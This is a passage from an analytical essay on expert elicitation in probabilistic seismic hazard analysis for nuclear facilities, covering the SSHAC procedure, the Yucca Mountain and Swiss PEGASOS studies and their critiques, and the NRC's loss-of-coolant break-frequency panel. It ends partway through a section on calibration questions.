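A small tree might have two source maps (weights 0.7 and 0.3), two maximum magnitudes (6.5 with weight 0.6 and 7.5 with weight 0.4) and two ground-motion models (weight 0.5 each). Of its eight paths, the one with the second map, the larger maximum and the second model has a weight of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The analyst runs the whole hazard calculation for each path, which gives eight weighted hazard curves, and uses them to compute the mean, the median and any other quantile of the yearly frequency.

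A logic tree looks like an event tree, but its branches are competing beliefs about the same earth, and more research might rule some of them out. In an event tree, both branches can happen at different times, since a pump that works in one accident may fail in the next. Each hazard curve includes the aleatory uncertainty about when and where the next earthquake will strike, while the spread between the curves shows the epistemic uncertainty.

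Experts can easily confuse uncertainty about a fixed value with variation by chance. For the 1987 draft of NUREG-1150, a group of experts weighted five pressures at which the Peach Bottom containment might fail. Budnitz and colleagues point out that this treats one of the five as the true pressure, and that a group that thought the failure pressure varied by chance would have needed a different question. The experts discussed the point at length, and each had understood the request somewhat differently.

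### How far apart the two studies were

Livermore and EPRI organised their experts differently. Livermore questioned experts individually, some about earthquake sources and others about ground motion, and combined their answers. EPRI had several teams of earth scientists each assess the sources. It had no expert panel for ground motion, and its own analysts chose a weighted combination of models. A ground-motion specialist with an unusual view could therefore directly affect the Livermore result but not the EPRI one.

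Both studies ranked the sites by hazard in roughly the same order. But according to the National Research Council, which reviewed the dispute, their mean frequencies for a given level of shaking differed by orders of magnitude before Livermore revised its work, with Livermore's consistently higher. The medians were closer, though Livermore's was still well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the council compared. Livermore's estimates were also much more uncertain. A regulator can use a shared ranking to decide which plants to inspect first, but not to determine whether any of them needs strengthening or whether earthquakes matter more than other hazards.

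When experts' estimates are averaged arithmetically, one high answer can account for most of the mean. If four experts say that damaging shaking occurs once in 100,000 years and a fifth says once in 1,000 years, the median is once in 100,000 years, but the equal-weight mean is about once in 4,800 years. According to Budnitz and colleagues, one outlying expert outweighed the others in this way in some earlier studies, producing a result that nobody, including the outlier, accepted as representative.

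Accounts of what caused the gap differ somewhat. The National Research Council reports that Livermore's own comparison, published in 1987, found three causes: the teams had counted earthquakes down to different minimum sizes, they had used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock conditions. Kotra and colleagues cite the same comparison for the conclusion that the difference came from how each team aggregated its experts' answers. These explanations are partly compatible, since the ground-motion model that enters the mean depends on how a team combines its experts' answers. But the minimum size and the soil correction are choices about what to calculate, which the teams could have agreed on beforehand.

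The best evidence came later, when Livermore elicited new judgments from its seismicity and ground-motion experts. The National Research Council says that the gap in the mean hazard then shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors, which it considered satisfactory given the other uncertainties. Since the revision mainly changed the elicitation, this suggests that much of the original gap came from how Livermore had asked its questions. It does not show that the lower figures were right. By then, people in the field knew that Livermore's first results were much higher than EPRI's, and checking either study would have required a few hundred thousand years of records.

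### The committee's diagnosis

In early 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its chairman was Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review group in the 1970s. The sponsors first wanted the seven members to reconcile the two studies, but the committee decided it would be more useful to recommend a better method. It looked for lessons in the old studies without trying to work out which was correct.

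The committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls in such studies are procedural rather than technical, a conclusion that fits the re-elicitation well. In its abstract, the committee went further and attributed differences between hazard results to procedure. That stronger claim is hard to justify, since the committee conceded elsewhere that no completely satisfactory explanation of the gap had emerged.

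Some of the procedural faults were about responsibility. In past studies, analysts had combined the experts' answers, and some experts felt that the final result had little to do with them. The experts had also had too little time to question each other in person, so misunderstandings went undiscovered.

Another fault was poor feedback, which can let an expert give an absurd answer without noticing. Suppose her best estimates for a source are a = 3 and b = 1. By the recurrence rule, earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more then occur once in 100 years, and those of magnitude 7 or more once in 10,000 years. She also thinks b could be as low as 0.8. If the analyst lowers b to 0.8 and leaves a at 3, the rates rise to once in 10 years and once in 400 years. She may have meant that b could be lower only if a were lower too, so that the rate of small earthquakes still fits the record. Showing her the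 resulting rates before anyone uses them would reveal the problem.

### Four levels of study

The committee did not expect every project to assemble a panel. The project leader picks one of four levels for each issue in a study, based on how uncertain and disputed the issue is, how much it affects the hazard, how much money is available, and how closely regulators and the public will look at the result.

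| Level | Who weighs the alternatives | How they learn about them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator | From the literature and experience |
| 2 | A technical integrator | Also by contacting the specialists behind the main theories and data |
| 3 | A technical integrator | Also by bringing those specialists together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts, led by a technical facilitator/integrator | Through workshops, followed by a formal elicitation of each panel member |

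A technical integrator is a person, team or company that takes responsibility for turning the available evidence into a weighted set of interpretations. Budnitz and colleagues illustrate the role with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. At Level 1, the integrator would read the earlier hazard studies and the research on prehistoric earthquakes in the region. At Level 2, the integrator might also call a geologist who believes large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years on average, and ask how well he can date them and how he knows they were large. If the bridge were important enough and the Wabash Valley question decisive, the integrator might hold a Level 3 workshop on that question alone and handle everything else at Level 1.

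In this example the geologist is a proponent, an expert who argues for one theory. A resource expert, such as someone who has mapped the local faults, explains the data to the others. An evaluator listens to both, challenges them, and decides how much weight each theory deserves. An integrator combines the evaluations into a single distribution. The same person may take on more than one of these roles, but has to know which one applies at any moment. A proponent who also serves as an evaluator has to consider every theory on its merits when assigning weights, rather than automatically giving all the weight to one.

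At Level 4, the technical facilitator/integrator, a person or small team, runs a panel of evaluators. They organise the debates and make sure the experts are disagreeing about the same thing, which is the facilitator's role, and as integrator they must produce and defend the final distribution. Few people could do all of this alone, so the committee expected a team of two or three who together knew earth science, hazard calculation and how to elicit probabilities.

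Peer reviewers check both the science and the procedure. The committee usually preferred them to follow the project from the start, because reviewers who see only the finished report may find a mistake that can't be corrected without repeating the work. But reviewers who do this may lose some independence after months of meetings with the team.

### Speaking for colleagues who are not in the room

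Budnitz and colleagues want every study, at any level, to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the informed technical community's interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the main spread around it, and the range extends to the extremes that are still technically supportable. The informed technical community's interpretations are those that all the relevant specialists would hold if they had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the panel.

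A Level 4 panel therefore answers in two stages. First, each expert acts as an evaluator and gives a best estimate, such as the typical acceleration from a magnitude 6 earthquake at a certain distance, along with its uncertainty. Then each expert estimates the average answer and the overall uncertainty that the whole informed community would give. Without contradicting herself, an expert might give 0.1 g as her own estimate and say that the community would probably settle on 0.15 g with a wider range.

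The second stage is supposed to reveal whether the panel is unrepresentative of the expert community. If four of five members report that the community would give a higher figure than they did, the integrator has reason to raise the result. Experts may also reach useful agreement at this stage on how opinion is divided, even if they will never agree on the right model.

The committee tried out parts of this approach in two workshops on ground motion. The participants still disagreed about which single model they would use, but when they could spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar. Discussion may have removed misunderstandings, or people who have just heard the same presentations may tend to divide their weights in similar ways. We can't tell which from the workshops, because the right weights are unknown.

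It is also unclear how anyone could check a second-stage answer. A survey could measure what seismologists think now, but the answer is about what they would think after a long process that most of them will never go through. An expert who tries to imagine this will probably assume that her colleagues would agree with her if they were properly informed.

### Against fixed formulas

The NUREG-1150 team had decided beforehand to give every expert equal weight. The SSHAC committee liked equal weights as an outcome but objected to committing to them in advance. It considered them appropriate only if the experts were a fair sample of the community, equally credible, and either independent of one another or equally dependent on shared data and models. The workshops, common data and careful choice of panel members are meant to create these conditions, and the integrator has to check afterwards that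 they hold.

The committee thought mathematical formulas that adjust for expertise and for overlap between experts were useful for testing assumptions, but not advanced enough to capture everything that matters. It was also wary of false consensus in groups. In its own procedure, the experts discuss the question, and the integrator looks at the results of several formulas, then decides and explains why.

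Much of this was a response to the outlier problem. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, meaning near-total destruction, would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five experts chosen as equally qualified, this expert gets a fifth of the weight. The organisers can't easily reduce that weight afterwards without replacing the expert's scientific judgment with their own. But if the aim is to represent the views of the whole seismological community, they can ask how many other seismologists share the expert's view. If even the expert agrees that only about one in a hundred do, the view should get a weight of 1/100.

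In the earlier example with five experts, giving the outlier a weight of 1/100 and dividing the rest equally among the other four lowers the mean frequency from once in 4,800 years to about once in 50,000. The outlier still accounts for half of the new mean.

A lone expert may be right. In the 1920s most American geologists rejected continental drift, and a fair sample of them would have given it very little weight. The committee responds that the integrator should ask whether a position is representative, not whether it is correct, and that the expert must have every chance to argue for it. This is a coherent rule for describing the state of a field, and probably a sensible one for a public body that must not pick its favourite scientist. But the resulting number is an estimate of what specialists believe, and it is a good estimate of the hazard only to the extent that their beliefs are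 good.

The rule also tends to lower the estimated hazard, which generally benefits plant owners. The committee advises the integrator not to bother reducing an expert's weight if the final answer would hardly change, and it notes that an unusually low estimate rarely has much effect on the mean. Dropping the high outlier in the five-expert example, by contrast, would lower the mean by a factor of about twenty. Nearly all adjustments made under this advice will therefore be downward, and the peer reviewers would need to look especially hard at a decision to reduce the weight of the most pessimistic expert.

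They should examine removals just as closely. The committee recommends that the organisers agree with the panel in advance on grounds for dropping a member, such as repeatedly arriving unprepared or refusing to consider more than one theory. These grounds are reasonable, but an expert who has considered every theory and found only one convincing may appear to be refusing to consider the others.

In rare cases, the committee allows an integrator to abandon numerical weights and do what it calls "weighing". Suppose two experts give different distributions because the first relies on a piece of evidence that the second considers irrelevant. An equal-weight average treats them the same at every value. An integrator who has studied their arguments might decide that the evidence is probably irrelevant at low values but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draw a curve that follows the second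 expert more closely at low values than at moderate ones. The integrator then shows the curve to both experts, considers their objections, and publishes the original distributions together with the reasons. Weighing uses information that averaging discards, but it gives the integrator a great deal of discretion, and another integrator could draw a different curve after hearing the same arguments.

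### The National Research Council's review

The NRC asked the National Research Council to review the committee's work while it was still in progress. The council's panel met with the committee three times and sent a member to observe some of the committee's own meetings. The panel knew that such close contact could compromise its objectivity, and agreed with the NRC to keep the committee at arm's length.

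The National Research Council's panel liked the facilitator/integrator idea and was impressed by the ground-motion workshops. It thought the committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful discussion can improve a hazard study. It also saw enough agreement after the second workshop to suggest developing a standard ground-motion model for the eastern United States, so that future projects would not each have to elicit a new one.

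The panel was less convinced by the second stage of the elicitation. It was not sure that experts can assess the view of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. This is a serious doubt, because the committee's case for reducing an outlier's weight depends on someone making that assessment.

The panel also found some of the statistical treatment more sophisticated than the data warranted. The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty helps when questioning experts and deciding what to research next, but the panel had reservations about its value to the people who use the results. The line between the two is sometimes ambiguous, and the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the analyst's choice of model. Budnitz and colleagues accept that the division is somewhat arbitrary, and note that where the line falls does not change the mean hazard, as long as the analysis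 includes all the uncertainty.

The panel recommended treating the committee's mathematical models for aggregating expert opinions as examples, not instructions. It suggested that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as combining them quantitatively. Analysts who weight experts by their performance on test questions would disagree, but neither the committee nor the panel ran a test that could settle this.

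The panel had also urged the committee to document how it drew lessons from earlier hazard studies. In the final report, the committee claims to have thoroughly reviewed many of them, but the panel found that the report referred to only two, Livermore's and EPRI's, and lacked the requested detail. The panel expected the full procedure to be costly and suited only to major critical facilities, and it complained that the committee gave little guidance on simpler methods for the rest.

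No one had yet carried out a complete Level 4 study under the new rules. The committee hoped that its method would keep results stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared, and that two groups applying it independently would reach comparable results. It defined "comparable" as overlapping within the broad uncertainty of each study. This test is fairly easy to pass, because two studies with wide enough ranges will overlap even if their means, which regulators often use, are far apart.

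## The SSHAC procedure at Yucca Mountain and the Swiss reactors

While the SSHAC committee was deliberating, two large hazard studies were under way at Yucca Mountain, one on volcanoes and one on earthquakes. Some people worked on both the guidance and the studies, so parts of the procedure were in use there before the committee published it. The organisers of the earthquake study gave the experts hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent" to remind them which role they were playing. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) classes both studies as Level 4, the most elaborate kind, in which a facilitator leads a panel of evaluators.

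### The volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain

Small volcanoes have erupted near Yucca Mountain in the past few million years. The Department of Energy needed to know how likely molten rock was to rise through the repository in the 10,000 years after it closed. The yearly probability is roughly the rate at which new volcanoes form in the region, multiplied by the share that would cut through the repository. In an invented example, if a volcano formed once every 250,000 years and 1 in 400 cut through the repository, the probability would be 1 in 100 million per year.

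Federal rules let the Department of Energy ignore any event with less than about 1 chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year. The experts' combined mean for volcanic disruption of the repository was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90% range from about 5 in 10 billion to 5 in 100 million. The mean exceeded the cut-off by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate, but because it was above the cut-off, the department had to model what an eruption would do to the waste.

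Ten experts, chosen from 70 candidates, produced this estimate. They had fifteen years of geological data from the site and worked for almost three years, attending workshops and taking two field trips. The NRC and other government bodies sent observers.

In the late 1990s, an aerial magnetic survey suggested that more old volcanoes might lie buried under the sediment west of the mountain. If so, volcanoes had formed more often than the experts had assumed. The department estimated that the new data would not change the hazard much, but it agreed with the NRC to repeat the whole analysis. The new panel asked the department to drill into several of the magnetic anomalies, and the project paused for a year during the drilling. The panel finished in 2008.

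According to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), the two sets of results were very similar, despite twelve years of new data and better methods. This was the first time anyone had repeated a Level 4 study at the same site. The agreement is encouraging in one respect, because the boreholes could have proved the first panel wrong about the number of volcanoes.

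The update is weak evidence that a different panel would have agreed, because six of the eight experts had served on the first panel and the same team of facilitators ran both studies. A year after the update, Hanks and colleagues wrote that the only way to verify that a panel has captured the views of its whole field is to repeat the process with different experts and perhaps different facilitators, and that nobody had done so.

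### Four Swiss plants

In 1998 the Swiss nuclear regulator asked for a Level 4 study to produce new earthquake hazard estimates for the country's four nuclear power plant sites, Beznau, Gösgen, Leibstadt and Mühleberg. The plant owners paid for the project, which took about four years and is known as PEGASOS after its German title. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004) describes it as the second Level 4 earthquake study, after the one at Yucca Mountain.

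PEGASOS had three panels of European experts. Four teams of three assessed where earthquakes start and how often. Five experts, working individually, assessed how strongly an earthquake shakes solid rock at a given distance. Another four assessed site response, meaning how the soil under each plant strengthens or weakens the shaking as it rises from the rock. The two facilitators, Norman Abrahamson and Kevin Coppersmith, were American because nobody in Europe had run such a study.

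No earlier study had used expert elicitation for site response. The panel had to judge how soil behaves in strong shaking. It also had to estimate the properties of the soil under each plant, which engineers can measure. The NRC later concluded that the project should probably have spent more on measurements.

At the level of shaking with a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the 85% quantile for the frequency was 20 times the 15% quantile. The comparable ratio at Yucca Mountain was 30. Most of this uncertainty came from the ground-motion models. Small earthquakes in Switzerland had produced fairly weak shaking, and the experts had very few records of large earthquakes from which to decide whether those would also shake the ground less than in the rest of Europe.

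The calculated mean hazard was higher than in studies from about fifteen years earlier. Abrahamson and colleagues found that the older studies had not properly included the scatter in ground motion. In the previous section's invented example, an analyst who left out the scatter would conclude that the magnitude 6 earthquakes never produce 0.2 g, although about 12% of them do. When the team added the scatter to the old calculations, the results were comparable to the new ones. According to the NRC, the old calculations also contained an error.

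The regulator accepted the study and recommended it for use in the plants' risk assessments. The owners were less happy with it. The peer reviewers reported to the regulator rather than to the project, which was unusual, so the owners knew little about how the procedure was working until they saw the results. The NRC now advises sponsors to attend the workshops as observers.

### Klügel's critique and the replies

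Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, attacked the study before its report was public. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (2005), he argued that the procedure can greatly overestimate the hazard in areas with few earthquakes, because of an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". He also reported that the preliminary results had failed every benchmark test he tried. The journal, *Engineering Geology*, published several responses, including one from Robert Budnitz and other members of the SSHAC committee. Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) wrote the longest defence of PEGASOS, *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*. Both sides had something at stake, since Klügel's employer faced a higher hazard estimate and the defence's ten signatories included both facilitators and several of the experts.

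Klügel is right that uncertainty can raise the mean. If the uncertainty about a frequency follows a lognormal distribution, the mean is e<sup>σ²/2</sup> times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the frequency's natural logarithm. A ratio of 20 between the 85% and 15% quantiles gives a σ of about 1.45, so the mean is about 2.8 times the median. With a ratio of 5, the mean is only about 1.35 times the median. Two studies with the same median can therefore give a regulator very different means. Something similar had happened in the eastern United States, where Allin Cornell found in 1992 that Livermore's means were higher than EPRI's largely because its uncertainty was wider.

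This is a flaw only if the experts' ranges are wider than the evidence justifies, which would make the mean too high. If the experts can't exclude a high frequency, the average over what they believe possible should include it. Most tests of experts have found that their ranges are too narrow. But those experts were stating their own beliefs, while SSHAC experts have to cover the interpretations of a whole field, which could easily lead them to widen their ranges a little at both ends.

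A wide spread between hazard curves also does not reliably indicate an inflated mean, because the spread depends partly on the analyst's choice of model. In an example from the National Academies' review of the SSHAC report, replacing a model of randomly placed earthquakes with one of an unknown number of faults in unknown positions greatly widens the spread but leaves the mean about the same.

Klügel's point about dependence between inputs is harder to dismiss. In a later paper, Klügel and co-authors (2006) argued that the methods cannot correctly model how large numbers of uncertain parameters depend on one another. The SSHAC committee had warned that an expert who lowers one recurrence constant may need to lower the other. If an analyst treats the two as independent, the logic tree will contain combinations that no expert believes, and some of them will have very high earthquake rates.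 But the same mistake can make the range too narrow when two inputs tend to be high together, because it then understates the chance of a very high hazard.

Abrahamson and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty in PEGASOS lay within each expert's own assessment, not in disagreement between experts. They took this as a good sign that the experts had considered other people's views, and it does mean that no single outlier determined the result, as one had at Livermore. But the same pattern would appear if the experts had all overstated their uncertainty, as Klügel suspected.

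The comparison with the older Swiss studies seems to me the strongest argument for the project, because it traces most of the increase to scatter that seismologists have measured in many countries.

The SSHAC procedure does not score experts on questions with known answers, so nobody could use their past accuracy to settle the argument about the width of the ranges. Experts must instead earn equal weights by studying the same data and taking full part in the workshops. Hanks and colleagues concede that the guidance offers no way to measure whether a panel has captured the views of its field. They write that a project can prove to a regulator only that it followed a structured and documented process. Klügel and colleagues objected more broadly that expert opinion cannot fill a gap in knowledge about the physics of earthquakes. The committee would probably have agreed, since it asked experts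 to describe the gap rather than fill it, but an owner can't tell from such a study whether the description is accurate.

Musson and colleagues replied that Klügel's benchmark tests were several new hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, rather than tests, and that a difference between two calculations doesn't show which is wrong. That reply is fair if the benchmarks were models and not measurements. The NRC writes that this exchange refuted Klügel's conclusion. It probably did refute his claim to have shown that the estimated hazard was too high, but it left open whether the experts' ranges were the right width.

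The owners nevertheless kept the procedure. According to swissnuclear (2024), the plant operators' association, the regulator's reviewers and the sponsor thought the uncertainty was rather broad and that further work might reduce it. The PEGASOS Refinement Project ran from 2008 to 2013. Its 25 key experts, from eight European countries and the United States, used new soil measurements, an updated earthquake catalogue and newer ground-motion models.

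This time the regulator's review team rejected part of the result, the project's earthquake-source model. It listed six objections and said nobody should use the model for hazard calculations or risk assessments. In its reply, swissnuclear (2015) disputed all six, defended how the experts had dealt with the earthquake catalogue, and attributed part of the dispute to different expectations of what the project should do. According to *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (Klügel, 2016), the two studies, both at the highest level, occupied the Swiss plants from 1998 to 2015. At the end of that period, the owners and the regulator's reviewers still disagreed about where Swiss earthquakes originate and how often they occur.

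### Tests against earthquakes, rocks and one reactor site

The model of earthquake sources is the easiest part of a hazard study to test, because even a quiet region has many small earthquakes on record. Roger Musson, who had defended PEGASOS against Klügel, was among those who wanted more such tests. In *Objective assessment of source models for seismic hazard studies*, Musson and Winter (2012) warn that reviews of expert judgment may simply add further judgments. They compared the recorded earthquakes of the United Kingdom with two source models, one from a global hazard map and one they had built to look credible but contain flaws. Two tests accepted the first model and conclusively rejected the second.

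Tests like these can reveal a bad map or a wrong rate, and a panel could run them before its final workshop. They are much less useful for checking estimates of the largest earthquakes, which are mostly missing from the record, and they don't test estimates of ground motion, which was the main source of uncertainty in Switzerland.

Geologists use precariously balanced rocks as evidence of how strong past shaking could have been. If a boulder has stood on a narrow base for thousands of years, no earthquake in that time can have shaken it hard enough to knock it over. Researchers found such rocks near the San Andreas fault in California, in places where a hazard analysis predicted stronger shaking over about 2,500 years than the rocks seemed able to survive. They suspected that the mismatch came from the predicted ground motion and its scatter.

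Seismologists usually estimate scatter by comparing records from many places. Some of the differences are permanent, because some sites always shake more than others. Treating all of the scatter as chance variation from one earthquake to the next is called the ergodic assumption. It implies that every site will eventually get the extreme shaking that actually occurs only at the worst sites. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, studies before about 2010 would have relied on this assumption, and later ones have generally relaxed it in part. PEGASOS was right to include the scatter that older studies had left out, but it may have included too much.

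The problem is worst at very low probabilities. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so the estimated shaking keeps increasing as the events considered become rarer. When analysts extended the Yucca Mountain earthquake study to 1 in 100 million per year, the ground motions were so extreme that the Department of Energy funded a five-year research programme to study them, including work on fragile rock formations and the physical limits on how much shaking rock can transmit. PEGASOS responded by asking its experts to estimate a maximum possible ground motion. Checking the results against physics exposed a fault in the far end of the distribution that a well-run panel had not noticed.

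An earthquake near a nuclear plant can also provide a test. In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck central Virginia, about 18 km from the North Anna plant, and at some frequencies the shaking exceeded the level the plant was designed for. Both reactors shut down safely and restarted in November, after inspections found no significant damage.

The designers of the older American plants based the design level of shaking on the largest earthquake they considered credible, without estimating how often stronger shaking would occur. Shaking above that level would therefore not by itself show that the hazard estimates had been too low. When analysts later estimated how often such shaking would occur, their median estimates for different plants varied by a factor of nearly a hundred.

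One such event is also very weak evidence about the rate. Suppose that 60 sites operate for 40 years, which makes 2,400 site-years. If shaking beyond the design level has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year at each site, the expected number of such events is 0.24 and the chance of exactly one is 19%. If the frequency is 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 2.4 and the chance of exactly one is 22%. A single event is almost equally likely under both rates, even though they differ by a factor of ten. The plant's survival is a separate finding about the strength of its pipes and buildings.

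### What the NRC changed

The NRC's 2012 guidance, which drew on these projects, advised against using the term "expert elicitation" for any SSHAC study, although the SSHAC committee had called its own procedure a formal, structured expert elicitation. Decision analysts use the term for a process that keeps experts largely independent of one another, whereas SSHAC experts share a database, challenge each other and try to represent their whole field. A Level 4 study is still a structured elicitation by the broader definition used so far. But the distinction is useful, because answers that emerge from months of shared workshops provide fewer separate pieces of evidence than independent answers to the same question.

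The NRC also gave much more attention to Level 3, at which a single team weighs the alternatives after hearing their proponents debate in workshops. Hanks and colleagues explain that one can always ask whether another Level 3 team would have reached a different result, whereas Level 4 produces several estimates of the same thing. Having several estimates gives more confidence in the result without necessarily making it better, and Level 4 takes more people, time and money.

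The first study planned at Level 3 was a ground-motion model for the eastern United States, which EPRI completed in 2004. It went somewhat wrong because the panel of specialists consulted by its three-person team had no responsibility for the final model and kept promoting their own. Later projects used larger teams and required every member to consider the whole field's views and share responsibility for the result.

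The main example of the newer approach is the earthquake-source model for the central and eastern United States, which the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly sponsored, starting in 2008. About fifteen seismologists, geologists and hazard analysts built a common database, updated the earthquake catalogue and held three workshops. They identified the important issues at the first, had proponents of rival interpretations debate each other at the second, and reviewed what their preliminary model implied for the hazard at the third. A similar project on ground motion followed, and the two were meant to replace the Livermore and EPRI studies whose disagreement had led to the SSHAC procedure.

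With a shared model, owners and regulators no longer have to argue about whose study to use. But the existence of two separate studies revealed the problem in the 1980s. If a single model covered half the country, an error by the team would affect every plant there, with no rival estimate to expose it. The peer reviewers are the main safeguard, and they come from the same small field. Hanks and colleagues write that only five or six people in the United States stand out as leaders on ground motion, and that the same people had appeared in one major study after another for twenty years or more. Kevin Coppersmith helped lead PEGASOS, co-signed its defence and is an author of the NRC's current guidance.

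That guidance is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). It strengthens the rules for Level 3, describes Levels 1 and 2 properly for the first time, and sets out how to decide whether an old study needs updating. It also keeps a change from the 2012 guidance to what the center, body and range must represent. The SSHAC committee wanted them to represent the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold, but since 2012 they have had to represent the "technically defensible interpretations".

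The old target, the views of the informed technical community, had confused people for years, and Hanks and colleagues call that community a hypothetical construct. The new target is what the evidence can support, which a team can at least argue about directly. This also seems to change how outliers are treated. Under the committee's reasoning, a view held by one seismologist in a hundred should get a weight of about 1/100. If the standard is defensibility, the weight should depend on the evidence for the view, so a lone expert with good evidence could get much more. The drawback is that the team itself decides what counts as defensible.

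The NRC has also returned to site response, which had caused difficulty in PEGASOS. In *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2*, Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure at two American sites to site response, which analysts had often handled outside the SSHAC process. They found that the epistemic uncertainty in elements of the site response was at least as large as that in the source and ground-motion models. The Swiss regulator was therefore right to insist that PEGASOS include this uncertainty, even if drilling would have been a better way to reduce it.

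It is less clear whether the higher levels change the results. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared the uncertainty in thirty hazard studies for individual sites, nearly all of them nuclear. Fourteen of the studies, including PEGASOS and its refinement, explicitly followed the SSHAC guidelines. A study's level had only a limited effect on how much uncertainty it reported, although the studies that had not used the procedure varied more among themselves. An earlier comparison for Beznau found that the two Level 4 studies reported about as much uncertainty as two national hazard studies and a regional one.

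The sample includes only three Level 4 studies, two of them at the same Swiss site, so it can't show that the extra work was wasted. The greater consistency of the SSHAC studies is roughly what the committee had hoped for. But consistency could mean either that the studies all measured the uncertainty well or that the analysts have learned what a normal result looks like. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest using their figures as a benchmark for future studies, but warn that analysts may then anchor on them.

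They also found, to their surprise, that the uncertainty in the level of shaking was about the same for shaking that occurs once in 475 years as for shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years. Seismologists have records that bear on the more frequent shaking but almost none that bear on the rarer kind, so one would expect them to be much less sure about it. Perhaps the same few ground-motion models account for most of the spread at both levels. The experts' ranges for the rarest shaking may also be too narrow, which is the reverse of Klügel's complaint.

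## A panel on pipe breaks too rare to observe

Seismologists can at least record a region's weaker earthquakes, but engineers have no such record for a reactor's largest pipes, because none has ever broken. A break in these pipes can drain cooling water faster than the plant's normal supply replaces it, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. In 2003 the NRC asked twelve specialists to estimate how often such breaks would happen. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) describes how the panel reached its estimates, some of which are below one in a billion per year.

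### How large a break must a plant survive?

American rules require a reactor's emergency cooling system to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the primary system, with water pouring from both ends. In most pressurized water reactors, that pipe is about 30 inches wide. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and preparing for it takes money and attention that might do more good elsewhere. In March 2003 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to consider basing the requirement on a smaller break. Plants would still have to cope with larger breaks, but under less strict assumptions. The NRC calls this cutoff the transition break size, and the staff used the size of break expected once in 100,000 years as a baseline for it.

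The existing estimates were not enough to determine that size. The Reactor Safety Study had fewer than 200 reactor-years of data, so it relied mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines and estimated 3 large breaks per 10,000 years. A 1999 study for the NRC multiplied the frequency of recorded leaks in reactor pipes by the chance that a leaking pipe goes on to break. It took that chance to be 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres, with a minimum of 1%. For pressurized water reactors, this gave about 4 large breaks per million years, roughly 80 times lower than the older estimate.

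However, the formula came from work on fatigue cracks, and some pipes break without leaking first. At the Surry plant in 1986, for example, flowing water wore away an 18-inch pipe elbow until it ruptured. The 1999 study also put all breaks wider than six inches into one class, so its estimates did not distinguish a 7-inch break from a 30-inch one.

Fracture models, which calculate how cracks grow, can make that distinction, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions. In one of the NRC's examples, moving a crack from tough steel to a weaker weld changed the probability of failure by up to five orders of magnitude. The panel's job was to combine evidence from the records and the models.

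### Ratios instead of probabilities

The staff first tried an elicitation on themselves, then chose the panel from 55 candidates. Every member had at least 25 years of relevant experience. The panel included employees of Westinghouse and the plant operator Exelon, two Europeans from the regulatory side, and several consultants and laboratory researchers. As on the NUREG-1150 panels, some members worked for companies with an interest in the result.

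The panel defined six classes of break by how fast water escapes, from more than 100 gallons a minute (a half-inch hole) to more than 500,000. Each class includes all larger breaks. The panel then listed the vulnerable pipes and other parts, along with the materials, loads and kinds of ageing that could make each one fail. It considered plants at 25, 40 and 60 years old.

The panellists could compare pipes instead of stating tiny probabilities directly. A few members first worked out break frequencies for base cases, each specifying a particular pipe, its material, its loads and how it ages. Some used operating records and others used fracture models. In the interviews, each panellist chose a base case and judged how many times more or less often other pipes would break.

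In an invented example, the base-case pipe breaks once in 10 million years. An expert thinks that a pipe with more crack-prone welds breaks five times as often, with a 90% range from half to fifty times as often. Her estimate is therefore once in 2 million years, with a range from once in 20 million to once in 200,000. The analysts added up estimates like this one to get each expert's total for each class of break.

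Asking for ratios to a base case avoids the tiny probabilities that people find hard to compare. In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (2005), Brothers, an outside reviewer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, thought that this overcame the difficulty. But it moves much of the difficulty into the base case. If the base case is a hundred times too low, every answer that relies on it will be a hundred times too low as well, even if the ratios are accurate. The panellists assessed the accuracy of the base cases and chose which calculation to use, and many preferred those based on operating records. They could still share an error, and the staff's training warned that people who start from a base case may stay too close to it.

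Each panellist spent a day with the interviewers and gave a middle value, a lower and upper bound, and the reasons for them. The panellists could revise their answers after the interview and again after a meeting on the preliminary results.

### The almanac test and the correction for overconfidence

At the first meeting, the panellists and some of the organisers practised on questions about older American men, such as how many there were and how many per 1,000 had diabetes. They gave a 90% range for each answer.

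| Question | Ranges containing the true answer |
|---|---|
| Number of men aged 65 or over | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Rates of six illnesses among them | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Ratio of illness rates, ages 45–64 to 65 and over | 69 of 96 (72%) |
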